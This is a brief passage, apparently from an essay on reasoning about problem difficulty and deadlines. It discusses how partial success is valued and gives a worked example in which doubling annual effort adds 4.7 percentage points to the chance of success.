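- **The value of partial success.** A late, weak or unfinished solution may be worth nothing or nearly as much as a complete one.

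For the running example, such a statement could read: "The threshold is log-uniform between 100 and 10,000 units. The deadline comes in 3 or 20 years, with equal probability. Others will add 20 units a year whatever we do, and a late or partial solution is worth nothing. Doubling annual effort for the next three years then adds 4.7 percentage points to the chance of success." A reader who expects others to add twice as much can easily redo the calculation.
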